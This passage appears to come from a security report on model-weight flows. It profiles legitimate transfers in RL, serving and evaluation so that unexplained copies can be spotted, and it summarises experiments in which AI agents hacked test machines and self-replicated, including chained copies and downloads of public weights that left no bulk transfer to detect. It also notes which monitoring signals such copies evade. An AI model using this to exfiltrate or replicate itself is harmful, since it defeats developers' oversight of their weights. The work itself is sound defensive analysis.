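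Measurements are close to this estimate. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model before and after updates in five kinds of reinforcement learning. On average, between 99.30 and 99.40 per cent of the BF16 weights were unchanged, although more than 99.4 per cent of the 32-bit master weights had changed. Fewer weights change in formats with coarser rounding. Only 0.07 per cent changed at 8 bits, compared with 2.4 per cent in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16.

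A delta update sends only the changed weights. About 95 per cent of the model's weight blocks contain at least one change, so the software has to list individual positions instead of skipping blocks. A position takes 4 bytes and a BF16 value takes 2, so each changed weight needs 6 bytes, compared with 2 bytes for every weight in a full copy. An update that changes 1 per cent of the weights is therefore 3 per cent of the full size. This is consistent with *Delta Weight Sync*, in the documentation of the training library verl, which puts the changed share at 1 to 3 per cent of the bytes. Hu and colleagues reduce the 6 bytes per changed weight to about 3.2 by storing the gaps between positions instead of the positions and compressing the values.

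For a 671-billion-parameter model, an uncompressed delta update has a calculated size of about 31 GB, compared with 1,342 GB for the full weights. In a test of a 106-billion-parameter model on 128 H100 GPUs without RDMA, a full update took 45.6 seconds and a delta update took 2.3 seconds. Both methods leave the receiver with exactly the same weights.

In *AReaL-DTE*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent deltas between clusters through Alibaba's ordinary cloud storage. Fewer than 2 per cent of the BF16 weights changed per update. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the compressed deltas were 2.5 to 2.9 GB, against 44.5 GB for a compressed full copy. Using measured local processing and median upload and download times, they estimate that at 1 gigabit per second a delta update takes 71 to 80 seconds and a full update about 18 minutes.

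Hugging Face built a similar feature into TRL, its reinforcement learning library. *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* describes a trainer that puts the changes in a storage bucket (a named container for files in the cloud), and the rollout side fetches them from there. The two sides need no shared cluster, RDMA or private network. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, Hugging Face measured 20 to 35 MB per step, where a full copy would have been 1.2 GB. The trillion in the title is extrapolated from tests on much smaller models, though the rounding argument gives no reason to expect large models to behave differently. The 671-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues examined had the fewest changes of the four they compared.

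### A hundred small updates and one full copy

We assume a 10 GB delta for the hypothetical one-trillion-parameter model. At the change rates Hu and colleagues measured, a compressed 16-bit delta would be about 19 GB and an uncompressed 8-bit delta about 3 GB, so 10 GB is a reasonable round figure.

100 updates × 10 GB = 1,000 GB = 1 TB

That is as many bytes as a complete 8-bit copy of the model. If the trainer sends an update every ten minutes, it sends that much in under 17 hours. An alarm that compares the total data sent to one destination with the size of the model would go off nearly every day.

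The hundred updates contain only the weights that changed, so they don't make up a complete model, and many of the same weights change repeatedly. Hu and colleagues found that by the tenth update, about three quarters of the changed positions in a typical weight block had changed before. If that pattern continued, with each update changing 0.6 per cent of the weights, a hundred updates would cover roughly a sixth of the weights at most. The rest exist only in the base, the full copy to which the receiver applies the changes. NVIDIA's *Remote Sparse-Delta vLLM Refit*, a design document for its system, therefore requires the same initial checkpoint on both clusters.

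Weight deltas still need checking, because a recipient who has the base model can use them to reconstruct the finished one. Many teams start from a public model, so anyone can download the base. Someone who has stolen a full copy could also use later deltas to keep it current. When deltas turn up somewhere unexpected, the investigator should find out whether the recipient could have the base. The first delivery to a new site also deserves more attention than later ones, because it includes the full copy.

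### Other data centres, rented machines and storage buckets

Developers buy chips in batches and put them where there is space and power, so the chips best suited to generating answers may not be in the same building as the trainer. Ye and colleagues tested this arrangement with a 9-billion-parameter model, placing 16 training GPUs in one data centre and 8 rollout GPUs in another. When each of the four rollout replicas fetched its own 20 GB copy of the weights across the link, every GPU waited 7.8 seconds. With TensorHub, one replica fetched the weights in 2.5 seconds and the others copied them locally in 0.45 seconds. This cut the traffic between the buildings from about 80 GB per update to 20 GB.

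The second pattern sends less data between the sites, but an analyst who sees only the link between them will count one copy when there are four. The first replica also looks odd, because a single machine receives a full model from far away and then sends it to its neighbours.

When a training run uses rented spare machines, the list of destinations for its weights can change by the hour. Cloud providers sell spare capacity cheaply but can take it back at any moment. Generating answers suits such machines because each machine works independently. *RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the price at about a quarter of the ordinary rate per GPU. In its system, a new machine with two H100 GPUs can join at any point during a training step. It registers with a manager program, pulls the latest weights over an ordinary network connection and starts generating answers. The machine may be in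 another data centre or another region. A 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which such a machine can receive in about ten seconds over its 50-gigabit connection.

Wu and colleagues tested models of 8 to 32 billion parameters by replaying recordings of machine availability on machines they had rented normally. In one recording, the provider repeatedly took a machine away and immediately supplied another. Every replacement pulls the whole model, so the log would show a series of full copies going to new addresses, each of which disappears soon after. Machines also come and go this way in production at ByteDance, where a program adds rollout workers when tasks pile up and spare GPUs are free, and the cluster can reclaim them without notice.

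A developer that works this way has to treat the rented machines as inside the weight boundary. The people who configured the training job may not have noticed that they were making this security decision. Some set-ups leave more of the model on the machines than others. vLLM's *Delta Weight Sync*, documentation for the training framework vime, describes a design (not yet enabled in vime) in which each rollout machine keeps a full checkpoint on its local disk and applies the deltas to it. If the machine is rented, the developer should find out what happens to the disk afterwards.

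Weight updates sent through cloud storage are also hard to tell from exfiltration. Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs rollout clusters in several regions, and they rebuild the weights from a chain of deltas in commodity cloud storage, according to Hu and colleagues. Fireworks AI's *frontier rl is cheaper than you think*, a post by a company that sells such training, says that its trainer can upload a delta after every step and update rollout clusters around the world within a few minutes. An upload of several gigabytes to a public cloud service every few minutes would alarm most security teams, but these systems are designed to work this way. The name of the service is almost no help in telling a routine upload from exfiltration, so the profile has to record the particular bucket, its owner and the accounts that can read it.

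Even full copies in a bucket or on a shared disk are sometimes routine. The vime documentation describes a fallback mode that writes a complete checkpoint to shared storage for every update when the trainer cannot connect directly to the rollout workers. For the hypothetical model at 16 bits per weight, that would be 2 TB every ten minutes.

### The flow profile and its irregularities

The profile below again uses the one-trillion-parameter model.

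| | Full update inside the cluster | Delta through storage | Worker joining or restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The trainer or another rollout worker | The trainer, then a named bucket | The trainer, another rollout worker or storage |
| Destination | Registered rollout workers | The bucket, then registered rollout workers | A newly registered machine |
| Size | 1 or 2 TB per replica | Usually 3 to 60 GB | A full copy, plus any later deltas |
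| Identity | The training job | The training job writes, the rollout service reads | The rollout service |
| Trigger | A finished training step | A finished training step | Registration with the manager |
| Timing | Every few minutes to tens of minutes | The same, with some delay for upload and download | Any time |
| Innocent irregularities | Slow workers, a new transfer method | Full resynchronisation, missed versions | Bursts of new machines, repeated pulls |

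Late workers are the most common irregularity. A worker in the middle of a long answer may collect its weights after all the others, and one that crashed may come back several versions behind. Hao and colleagues deliberately shut down rollout replicas mid-run. The trainer carried on with the rest, and each replica received the current weights at the first update after its return. With deltas, a late worker may have to read a series of old files first or start again from a full copy. AReaL-DTE publishes a manifest with each version that lists the files, their lengths and checksums, and the version they build on. The receiver checks that its own copy is the right base before it applies anything. An investigator can use the same manifest to check whether a burst of reads is one worker catching up.

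A full resynchronisation produces a sudden 2 TB transfer in a stream of much smaller ones. According to the GitHub description of the code that adds deltas to TRL, "anchor" files contain complete weights, deltas are sent between them, and a failed delta can leave a worker with outdated weights until the next anchor. The design therefore calls for a large file at regular intervals or soon after a recorded failure. A missing update can also be routine, because AReaL-DTE publishes nothing when no weights have changed.

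Transfers to added capacity are harder to judge because the destinations are new. If a team doubles its rollout workers for a weekend, dozens of unfamiliar machines may each pull the full model within minutes. To avoid interrupting the existing rollout machines, checkpoint-engine serves the new ones from the existing machines' memory, so the source will also differ from the normal one. The first thing to look for is a registration or scaling decision that came before the pull.

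Unlike backups and checkpoints, a rollout worker receives weights in order to send answers back, which provides a further check. RLBoost's manager collects those answers piece by piece and tracks which machine is producing them. A machine that pulls every new version of the weights but never returns an answer is not doing a rollout worker's job. It may be stuck, or the provider may have reclaimed it before it finished anything, which the provider's records can confirm. The sandboxes in which an agent runs its code during training also return results, but they do not need the weights, so even a small delta sent to one of them needs an explanation.

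## Copies made for serving and evaluation

A finished model may run on hundreds of machines, some in other companies' data centres, and the set of machines changes with demand. Evaluation teams and researchers make further copies. Release and scaling software usually records the serving copies well enough for an investigator to explain them, but the copies that researchers make by hand are harder to account for.

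### From the registry to chip memory

A finished model first enters a registry, a catalogue of approved versions and their files. *Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads*, an article by the open-source registry project Harbor, argues that a team must be able to trace any deployment to an exact set of files that nobody can alter. If weights turn up somewhere unexpected, the registry is the best place to identify their version.

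Engineers then convert the weights, often to a lower precision, for the machines that will run them. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a report by the company Scitix.AI on fast loading, describes software that does all this work once, in advance. It divides the model among the chips, lowers the precision and saves the bytes in the exact order in which chip memory will hold them, so every later start is a plain copy. For a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the original checkpoint is 805 GB, but the four chips that run it hold 217 GB each, or 868 GB in total, because the layout in memory is less compact and each chip needs its own copy of some weights. An investigator who compares memory contents with the checkpoint should expect differences of this kind.

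Before the upload, release software can compute a checksum for each file, list the checksums in a manifest and sign the manifest with a private key. A serving machine verifies the signature and recomputes the checksums before it loads anything, so it rejects altered files. The signature is not evidence that the recipient was entitled to the files, because a stolen copy has the same valid signature.

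The files then go to storage in each region where the model will run. Serving machines often read them through a cache, which keeps recently used files close by. *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (Dai, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a cache that releases a file only after an integrity check and uses one download for simultaneous requests for the same file.

Finally, the machine reads the weights into its ordinary memory and passes them to its chips. In *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured start-up times of 57 to 85 seconds for models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Loading the weights took only 5 to 11 per cent of that time, while compiling the model and measuring memory took much of the rest. So a machine that has not answered a user 40 seconds after receiving its weights is behaving normally.

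When requests stop, the serving software removes the model from the chips to make room for another. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu et al., 2026) describes a system at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, that puts idle models to sleep by moving their weights into the machine's ordinary memory. Waking a large model on eight chips takes about 4 seconds, compared with over four minutes for starting it from scratch. The researchers replayed a week of requests to services on 1,100 chips. Each chip would wake about 99 times a day if services went to sleep after 60 idle seconds, and 2.8 times if they went to sleep after half an hour. A 1 TB model that woke 99 times a day would generate 99 TB of traffic if it read its weights from storage each time, but none if the weights stayed in the machine's own memory.

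After a model is evicted from the chips, copies may remain in ordinary memory, on disk or in a shared cache, and a count of copies has to include them. Idle models are common. The fleet that Shi and colleagues studied had about 4,000 chips, and some 3,000 of them belonged to services with no user requests, which the platform kept for rollbacks and later tests. A loaded model that nobody uses is therefore weak evidence of anything improper, although someone should know why it is there.

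### Autoscaling and fan-out

Autoscaling software starts and stops instances of a model as demand changes. An instance is a group of chips that holds one complete copy of the weights. *InstantInfer* (2026) lists other ordinary reasons to load a model again: a request for a model that was not running, new weights, a change in how the model is split among chips, or a crash. An analyst who checks only for a rise in user traffic would be unable to explain most of these reloads.

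*BLITZSCALE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a recording in which requests rose fivefold within two seconds. Loading weights from a local disk is too slow for such bursts, since even an 8-billion-parameter model takes 12.8 seconds at 10 gigabits per second. Loading from a machine's ordinary memory is faster, but only if the weights are already there. In the paper's test of an earlier system that cached models for five minutes, 20 to 46 per cent of loads missed the cache. Many misses happened when several instances started together, because some of them started on machines that had not run the model recently.

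BlitzScale instead copies weights over the fast network between chips, from instances that are already serving users:

1. A monitor detects that load has passed a limit and works out how many new instances to start.
2. A central manager looks up which chips and machines already hold the model.
3. A planner arranges the new machines in chains and avoids network links that carry user traffic in the same direction.
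4. The first machine in a chain receives one layer and forwards it to the next machine while the following layer arrives.
5. A new machine can start computing with its first few layers and hand the results to an older machine, which finishes the answer.

In one test, BlitzScale loaded the weights into six instances of a 24-billion-parameter model in 1.2 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds when loading from each machine's own memory. The cluster needs at most one cached copy of each model in ordinary memory, for use when no instance is running.

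The chain is much faster than letting every machine read from one source. Let M be the model's size, B the speed of each link, N the number of new machines and K the number of equal pieces into which the software cuts the model. If all N machines share one source, the transfer takes

N × M/B

In a chain, the last machine has everything after

M/B × (1 + (N − 1)/K)

Copying 1 TB to 100 machines over links of 100 gigabits per second takes 8,000 seconds, or over two hours, from the shared source. The chain takes 82 seconds with the data split into 4,000 pieces. Real transfers take longer than these ideal times, but measurements show the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues recorded 2.1 seconds for the shared source and 0.3 seconds for the chain with eight new machines in one rack.

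Out of context, a chain in a network log could be mistaken for a self-spreading program, because each machine receives a full copy of the model and all but the last send one on. The planner's record distinguishes the two because it lists every machine in the chain before the transfer starts.

The source machine may have no record of which machines read its weights, as with RDMA transfers during reinforcement learning. In FlashBoot, the source machine publishes a 64-byte handle to its memory and then takes no further part. Other machines in the rack use the handle to read the weights directly, if a security service for the rack's network permits it.

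Central storage can also become busy suddenly when new workers fail to fetch weights from their neighbours. Runway, a developer of video models, describes in *60x Faster Cold Starts* how new workers look in a shared directory for a neighbour with the same model version. If any chip in a group fails to find one, the whole group downloads the files from central storage instead. A fault in the directory could therefore cause dozens of full downloads within minutes, without a new release or a rise in demand.

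Some serving systems split the download of a model's weights across machines. In *ShuntServe* (2026), which serves models on rented spare capacity, each machine fetches only its own part of the weights. *HydraServe* (2025) has several servers fetch a model in parallel, which made starts up to 4.7 times faster than with a standard serving program. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of such systems, HydraServe later merges these workers into single endpoints. Four machines, for example, may therefore each read part of a model before one of them holds a complete copy.

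### One release to 500 instances

Suppose the developer releases the 8-bit version of the one-trillion-parameter model to 500 instances, 100 in each of five regions.

500 instances × 1 TB = 500 TB

The instances receive 500 TB in total however the weights reach them. The amount that central storage sends depends almost entirely on the method.

| How the instances get the weights | Full reads of central storage | Volume in its log | Where the other traffic appears |
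|---|---|---|---|
| Each reads central storage | 500 | 500 TB | Nowhere |
| One shared cache in each region, empty at first | 5 | 5 TB | 500 TB in the cache logs |
| One instance in each region reads, then neighbours pass the weights on | 5 | 5 TB | 495 TB between serving machines |
| Each restarts from weights in its own memory | 0 | 0 TB | Local records only |

If central storage can send one terabit per second, 500 separate reads of a model of about 1 TB take 67 minutes, so a large developer has a strong reason to avoid them. CNCF's *The problem* (2026), a post by a foundation that hosts open-source cloud software, gives a similar example for its tool Dragonfly. Sending a 130 GB model separately to 200 machines means sending 26 TB from the source, but if the machines share pieces with one another, the source sends only about 130 GB.

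Dai and colleagues timed ten simultaneous readers of an 18.84 GB model. Reading directly from cloud storage took 4,311 seconds, while reading from a shared cache took 193 seconds. The direct readers shared an internet connection with download speeds of roughly 33 to 54 megabytes per second, and the researchers had filled the cache beforehand. A faster connection would reduce the time saved, but the number of full reads in the storage log would still drop from ten to zero.

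If central storage sends 500 TB in a day, one unexplained read of 1 TB adds 0.2 per cent to the total. If caching reduces the expected total to 5 TB, the same read adds 20 per cent, and a sixth reader is easy to spot in a list of five. Caching therefore makes the central log much more useful, but it also moves most of the copying to caches and serving machines, which need their own logs.

Shared memory could further reduce the number of visible transfers. In Kim and colleagues' system, the first server to start a model puts the model's weights in a shared memory pool, and other servers load them from there directly onto their chips. They tested this with two servers and an emulated pool. If developers adopt the design, a log of file copies could show one copy for a whole group of servers.

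An undersized cache can instead increase reads from central storage. If a region's cache holds only 0.8 TB, it may evict the first files before the last instance has read them, then fetch them again. In the worst case, that region alone could read central storage a hundred times. The repeated reads would all come from the same cache and be for the same release, and the cache's eviction records would show why they happened.

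### Replication to other regions and clouds

Developers put copies in several regions to shorten delays for users and to keep the service running if one region fails. An administrator can set this up once with a storage replication rule, for example one that copies every new object in the release folder to four other regions. When an upload finishes, the storage service checks the object's name against the rule, queues a copy job and sends the object under its own service identity, without further human action.

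The rule copies each object separately. If the 1 TB release consists of 100 files of 10 GB, the rule creates 400 transfers and moves 4 TB. The transfers may finish in any order, and those to a busy region may lag by hours. If an engineer uploads one corrected file, the rule creates four more transfers. As with backup rules, the investigator has to find out who approved the rule and whether it was meant to cover that folder.

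Replication rules often have two features that make copies harder to inventory. They commonly copy only objects added after the rule was created, so a new region may receive the next release automatically but need a separate bulk job for the current one. Depending on the settings, they may also leave remote copies in place when someone deletes the original, so a team that deletes a withdrawn model in its home region may still have copies elsewhere.

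The destination of a legitimate copy may belong to another company. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes two such arrangements. In one, a developer rents machines and runs its own serving software on them. In the other, a cloud company offers the model as its own service. The paper's examples of these cloud platforms are Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI services. Anthropic offers Claude through Bedrock and Vertex AI. The paper also covers deployment at edge sites near users and on customers' own premises.

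A transfer from a developer to Amazon or Google may thus be part of a normal release. As with storage buckets, the flow profile has to name the exact account and region, and the agreement that allows the weights to be there. For some models, it should also require the weights to stay encrypted until they reach approved hardware.

### Encrypted provisioning

A developer can place weights on another company's machines without letting that company read them. The design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe relies on attested hardware, which can prove cryptographically what program it is running:

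1. The developer encrypts the weights and uploads them. The encrypted files can sit in ordinary cloud storage.
2. The serving machine starts a program inside a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that even the machine's operating system cannot read, and copies the encrypted files into it.
3. The hardware measures the program and signs a document that contains the measurement and a temporary public key.
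4. A key service checks the document. If the program is an approved one, the service encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
5. The program inside the protected area recovers the key and decrypts the weights there.

This is a reference design, and its publication does not establish that Anthropic serves Claude this way. If a developer does use it, different evidence matters, because a cloud company can hold the complete file without being able to read the weights, as with an encrypted backup. The weights become readable when the key service releases the key.

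Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key that decrypts the weights. If each instance needs the key once, deploying a model to 500 instances should produce about 500 log entries, plus one for every restart that has to decrypt the weights again. An investigator can compare these entries with the scheduler's list of instance starts. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when an approved machine has to decrypt the weights, which would make a request at any other time stand out.

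Training usually produces readable weights outside the protected hardware, and the paper advises destroying the readable copy after encryption. An insecure backup would defeat the protection. Someone who takes over the developer's cloud administrator account may also be able to change the rules for releasing the key, so a change to those rules deserves at least as much attention as a large transfer.

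Fast copying between neighbours is hard to combine with this design. BlitzScale and FlashBoot use links between chips, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of those links outside their paper's scope. A developer who wants both has to keep unencrypted weights from reaching a machine that has not passed the hardware check. A key log would not record a copy that one approved chip sends directly to another after decryption.

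RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement, with separate compartments and data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. Ordinary commercial serving, with its frequent updates and changing sets of machines, will probably remain much harder to monitor.

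### Copies for testing

Developers test models during training. An evaluation program monitors the checkpoint store for the marker that shows a save is complete. It then starts a temporary instance, loads the weights without the optimiser's averages, runs a fixed set of tests, records the scores and shuts the instance down. This process explains many weights-only reads of the checkpoint store.

Take the run that saves every 30 minutes. If the program tests every eighth checkpoint, it makes six copies a day.

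6 × 2 TB = 12 TB per day

If three test teams each start their own instance, they copy 36 TB in total. Each copy should have a checkpoint number, a test configuration and, later, a set of scores. A failed test leaves an error message instead of scores, and the program often reloads the same checkpoint to retry.

New tests cause the largest unexpected reads. A team that invents a useful benchmark may want results for the entire training run. In the earlier retention example, that means reading all 33 checkpoints, or 66 TB of weights, over a weekend, including some that are a month old. Engineers looking for when a fault appeared read checkpoints in a stranger order. They test one from the middle of the run, then one from the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. These reads jump back and forth in time, but an analyst who has the test results can see why each checkpoint was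 chosen.

Outside evaluators of closed models usually receive access to a running model rather than its weights. In published accounts of tests by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and by the UK's AI Security Institute, the evaluators generally send prompts to a model that the developer hosts. The developer can give them more access than an ordinary customer gets, for instance by switching off some safeguards, without sending them the weights. Open-weight models are different because anyone can download them.

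With this kind of access, evaluators cannot inspect the model's internal computation or retrain it unless the developer provides a way to do so, such as running their experiments on the developer's machines. Private agreements may allow other arrangements, but an investigator should accept "external evaluation" as an explanation for closed weights arriving at an outside address only if an agreement specifically covers the transfer.

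Red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses, can also do most of their work on a running model without their own copy of the weights. But a team testing whether retraining can remove the model's safeguards needs a copy it can change. It may put that copy on an isolated machine with unusual software and a restricted network, which looks suspicious to people outside the project. Like a training sandbox, the sandbox where a tested agent runs its code does not need the weights.

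### Research copies

Researchers make the least regular copies because they choose almost every detail themselves. A deployment program uses the same account, folder and sequence of steps each time, but a researcher may copy a checkpoint late at night to meet a paper deadline, put it on whichever machine is free and rename it "test2". The reason for the copy may exist only in a chat message or the researcher's memory.

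Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a model, need to change the code that runs it and record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each piece of text. Some projects read one layer hundreds of times and never touch the rest. Others save a lot of data. In a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer, stored at 2 bytes each, every token (a word or part of one) produces 1.3 MB of activations. Recording 1.5 million tokens takes about 2 TB, as much as a 16-bit copy of a one-trillion-parameter model. An analyst can confirm from the files' format that they contain no weights.

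Investigators can overlook fine-tuned variants. Retraining all the weights produces another 2 TB model that may be as capable as the original, but a search for known files will miss it because its checksums match nothing in the registry. Training only a small adapter produces a file of perhaps a few gigabytes, which is useless without the base model. A record of each variant's parent lets investigators recognise both kinds.

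Research copies also tend to remain after the experiment ends. The researcher changes teams, and people are reluctant to delete a model they might need to reproduce a result. OpenAI's clean-up after the July incident had to cover research copies too. Each forgotten copy makes the inventory less reliable and makes it easier to dismiss the next unexplained copy as an old experiment.

A developer can make researchers' copies of model weights more regular by providing a single tool that fetches the weights, records the owner and purpose, limits the destinations and sets an expiry date. The tool has to be faster than copying by hand, or busy people will avoid it. Once most researchers use it, a manual copy becomes unusual enough to investigate.

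### Flow profiles for serving and evaluation

The profiles below use the same model, with a 1 TB version for serving and 2 TB of weights for tests.

| | Release | Scaling | Regional replication | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The registry or regional storage | A cache, a neighbour or the machine's own memory | Storage in the home region | The checkpoint store or registry |
| Destination | Approved serving machines | Machines assigned by the scheduler | Named storage accounts | Temporary test machines |
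| Size | 1 TB per instance, up to 500 TB in total | 1 TB per new instance, in full or in parts | 1 TB per region | Usually 2 TB per instance |
| Identity | The deployment service | The serving platform | The storage service | The evaluation service |
| Trigger | An approved release | Demand, a crash or a new configuration | Each new object | A finished checkpoint or a new test |
| Timing | Minutes to days, often in stages | Any time, sometimes many times a day | Soon after upload, with delays | During training and before release |
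| Innocent irregularities | Rollback, a paused release | Failover, failed neighbour transfers | A new region, repeated uploads | Retests, reads of many old checkpoints |

The table has no column for copies that researchers make by hand, because a single profile of them would have to allow almost any source, destination and time. An analyst has to rely on the owner's explanation of such a copy and any supporting records.

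A failover happens when one region stops working and others take over its users. If a region with 100 instances fails at two in the morning, the remaining regions may load up to 100 TB of weights within a few minutes, even though there has been no release and total users are falling. Health alarms from the failed region should come before the copies. When the region recovers, its machines may load the weights again.

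A rollback replaces a faulty release with an earlier version. Machines that kept the old weights can switch with hardly any traffic, while the rest fetch files that nobody has read for weeks. The version number goes down, and engineers may act first and record the reason afterwards. Even so, the deployment service should carry out the rollback and put all the affected machines on the same old version. A rollback does not explain why a machine outside the serving fleet would fetch that version, even if the fetch happens at the same time.

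Opening a new region is the hardest case because the storage account, machines and network addresses are all unfamiliar. The first transfer may include every model the developer currently serves, plus older versions for rollback. Engineers will probably run it by hand, since the replication rule covers only later uploads. Two people should confirm the region's entry in the list of approved sites before the first readable weights arrive. If someone adds the entry only after an alarm, the investigator should treat the copy as unexplained until the people who ordered the region can account for it.

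## How models have copied or replaced weights in tests

The profiles so far describe copies that somebody meant to make, even if they were poorly documented. Almost everything researchers know about copies that nobody intended comes from experiments. These measure capability, which is whether a model can copy weights when told to, and propensity, which is whether it tries without being told. A model that can copy itself on command may never try to do so otherwise, and one that tries may fail.

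### From separate skills to a complete copy

Researchers first tested the skills needed for self-replication one at a time. RepliBench, a test suite from 2025, has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting weights out, running them on other machines and staying there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 15 of the 20 families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That standard is lenient, since a model with only a 7 per cent chance of success per attempt would meet it. In tests by Pan and colleagues, also in 2025, an open-weight model copied itself in 70 per cent of trials, but the researchers gave it direct access to the receiving machine.

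Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade Research, tested whether a model could carry out every step in one run. Each run used two isolated environments on a GPU server. One held the agent and a set of weights, and the other ran a website with a planted security flaw. The researchers prompted the agent to break into the second environment and install a working copy of the model and its harness there. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

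| Model | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 26 | 1 | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's | 40 | 4 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's | 82 | 46 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

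In this test, the Claude and GPT agents copied Qwen's weights instead of their own because they could not reach the servers where their own models run. The 29 successes with Opus 4.6 are therefore good evidence that it can break into a vulnerable machine and set up a model there, but not that it could obtain its own weights, which is probably the hardest part for a closed model.

The percentages leave out refusals, which makes sense for measuring capability. If refusals count as failures, the rate falls from 33 to 15 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 19 to 7 per cent for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The samples are also small, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 22 to 47 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B and 65 to 90 per cent for Opus 4.6. Even so, the improvement over time is too large to be chance. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, and Opus 4.6 came out nine months later.

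The success rates undercount stray copies because they leave out runs in which the model transferred the weights but didn't get them working. Qwen3.6-27B got the weights onto the target in 27 runs but got them working in only 16. Claude Opus 4.5 transferred them in 32 runs and got them working in 6. A failed replication can therefore leave a complete set of weights on a machine where nothing runs them, and an investigator who searches only for running copies of the model would miss it.

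Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines from three cloud providers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first. The agent broke into the second machine, copied its weights, harness and prompt there, and started the new copy, which did the same to the third. A working copy was running on the fourth machine 2 hours and 41 minutes after the start, or about 54 minutes per copy, without human help.

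This was one demonstration, so it gives no success rate. In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the researchers restarted each stage from a saved copy of an earlier success. The model succeeded in 9 of 47 runs at the first stage, 10 of 114 at the second and 6 of 94 at the third. If the stages were independent, a chain of all three without these restarts would succeed about once in a thousand tries. The smaller model would presumably do better.

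### What an observer could have seen

Every successful copy left traces. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new inference servers (programs that run a model and answer requests) and network scanning. Most of these also occur in routine work, so the table compares what happened in the tests with the ordinary copies described earlier.

| What happened in the tests | Routine copy it resembles | What would give it away |
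|---|---|---|
| A full set of weights reached a machine that had never held one | Scaling up, opening a region | No deployment or scaling record names the machine |
| The machine running the model usually sent the weights | Serving machines passing weights to their neighbours | The transfer is missing from the planner's list |
| An inference server started after the transfer | A new serving instance | The service sends it no users, and no training job expects its answers |
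| The agent's harness and prompt arrived as well | Few, if any | A serving machine normally has no use for an agent's instructions |
| The new machine sent the weights on | Loading in a chain | The receiving machine belongs to no planned chain |

The third row takes time to check, because a real serving machine may also sit idle for a while. The fourth is probably the most distinctive, but an investigator would have to examine the receiving machine to find it.

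The transfers had no common signature. The agents used several standard file-copying tools, so a rule that looks for one particular command would catch only some of the copies. Each new server also had its own folders, start-up scripts and settings. Size is also only a partial guide. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B took up about 119 GB, consistent with one byte for each of its 122 billion weights. That is about a seventeenth of the size of the one-trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, so an alarm set for the larger model would not go off.

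Air and colleagues say each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and contrast this with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant. The comparison is a little unfair because the median covers many kinds of intrusions at many companies. A developer that monitors its weights closely should detect one faster, but it would still need automatic alarms to respond within the hour.

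In some runs, no weights left the source machine. The agent worked out that the Qwen model was publicly available and had the target download it from Hugging Face. The researchers had not suggested this, and they saw it most often with Opus 4.6. Monitoring would have recorded no bulk transfer on the source machine and, on the target's network, a download from one of the most popular sites in machine learning.

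This route works only for weights that are already public, so it doesn't directly threaten a developer's closed model. It also falls outside the definition of self-exfiltration, because the weights were already outside the developer's control. But an agent driven by a closed model could use this route to set up an open model elsewhere, and the closed model's developer would find no missing weights to investigate.

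### How far the tests are from a real network

The targets were deliberately easy. Each website had a single weakness and none of the usual defences, such as firewalls, limits on repeated requests or intrusion detection. The researchers named the machine to attack in the prompt. The sites exposed login details in a way that real websites rarely do. Euronews (2026) also stressed that the systems were intentionally vulnerable and the setting was controlled.

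Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding machines that are reachable, poorly protected and equipped with enough GPU memory. Few servers on the internet meet all these conditions today. But machines with powerful GPUs are common inside a developer's own network, so developers can rely much less on this obstacle to prevent unauthorised internal copies.

A later study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), describes tests at Anthropic in which a 9-billion-parameter model got inference running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* that the researchers also ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second,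 so a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes.

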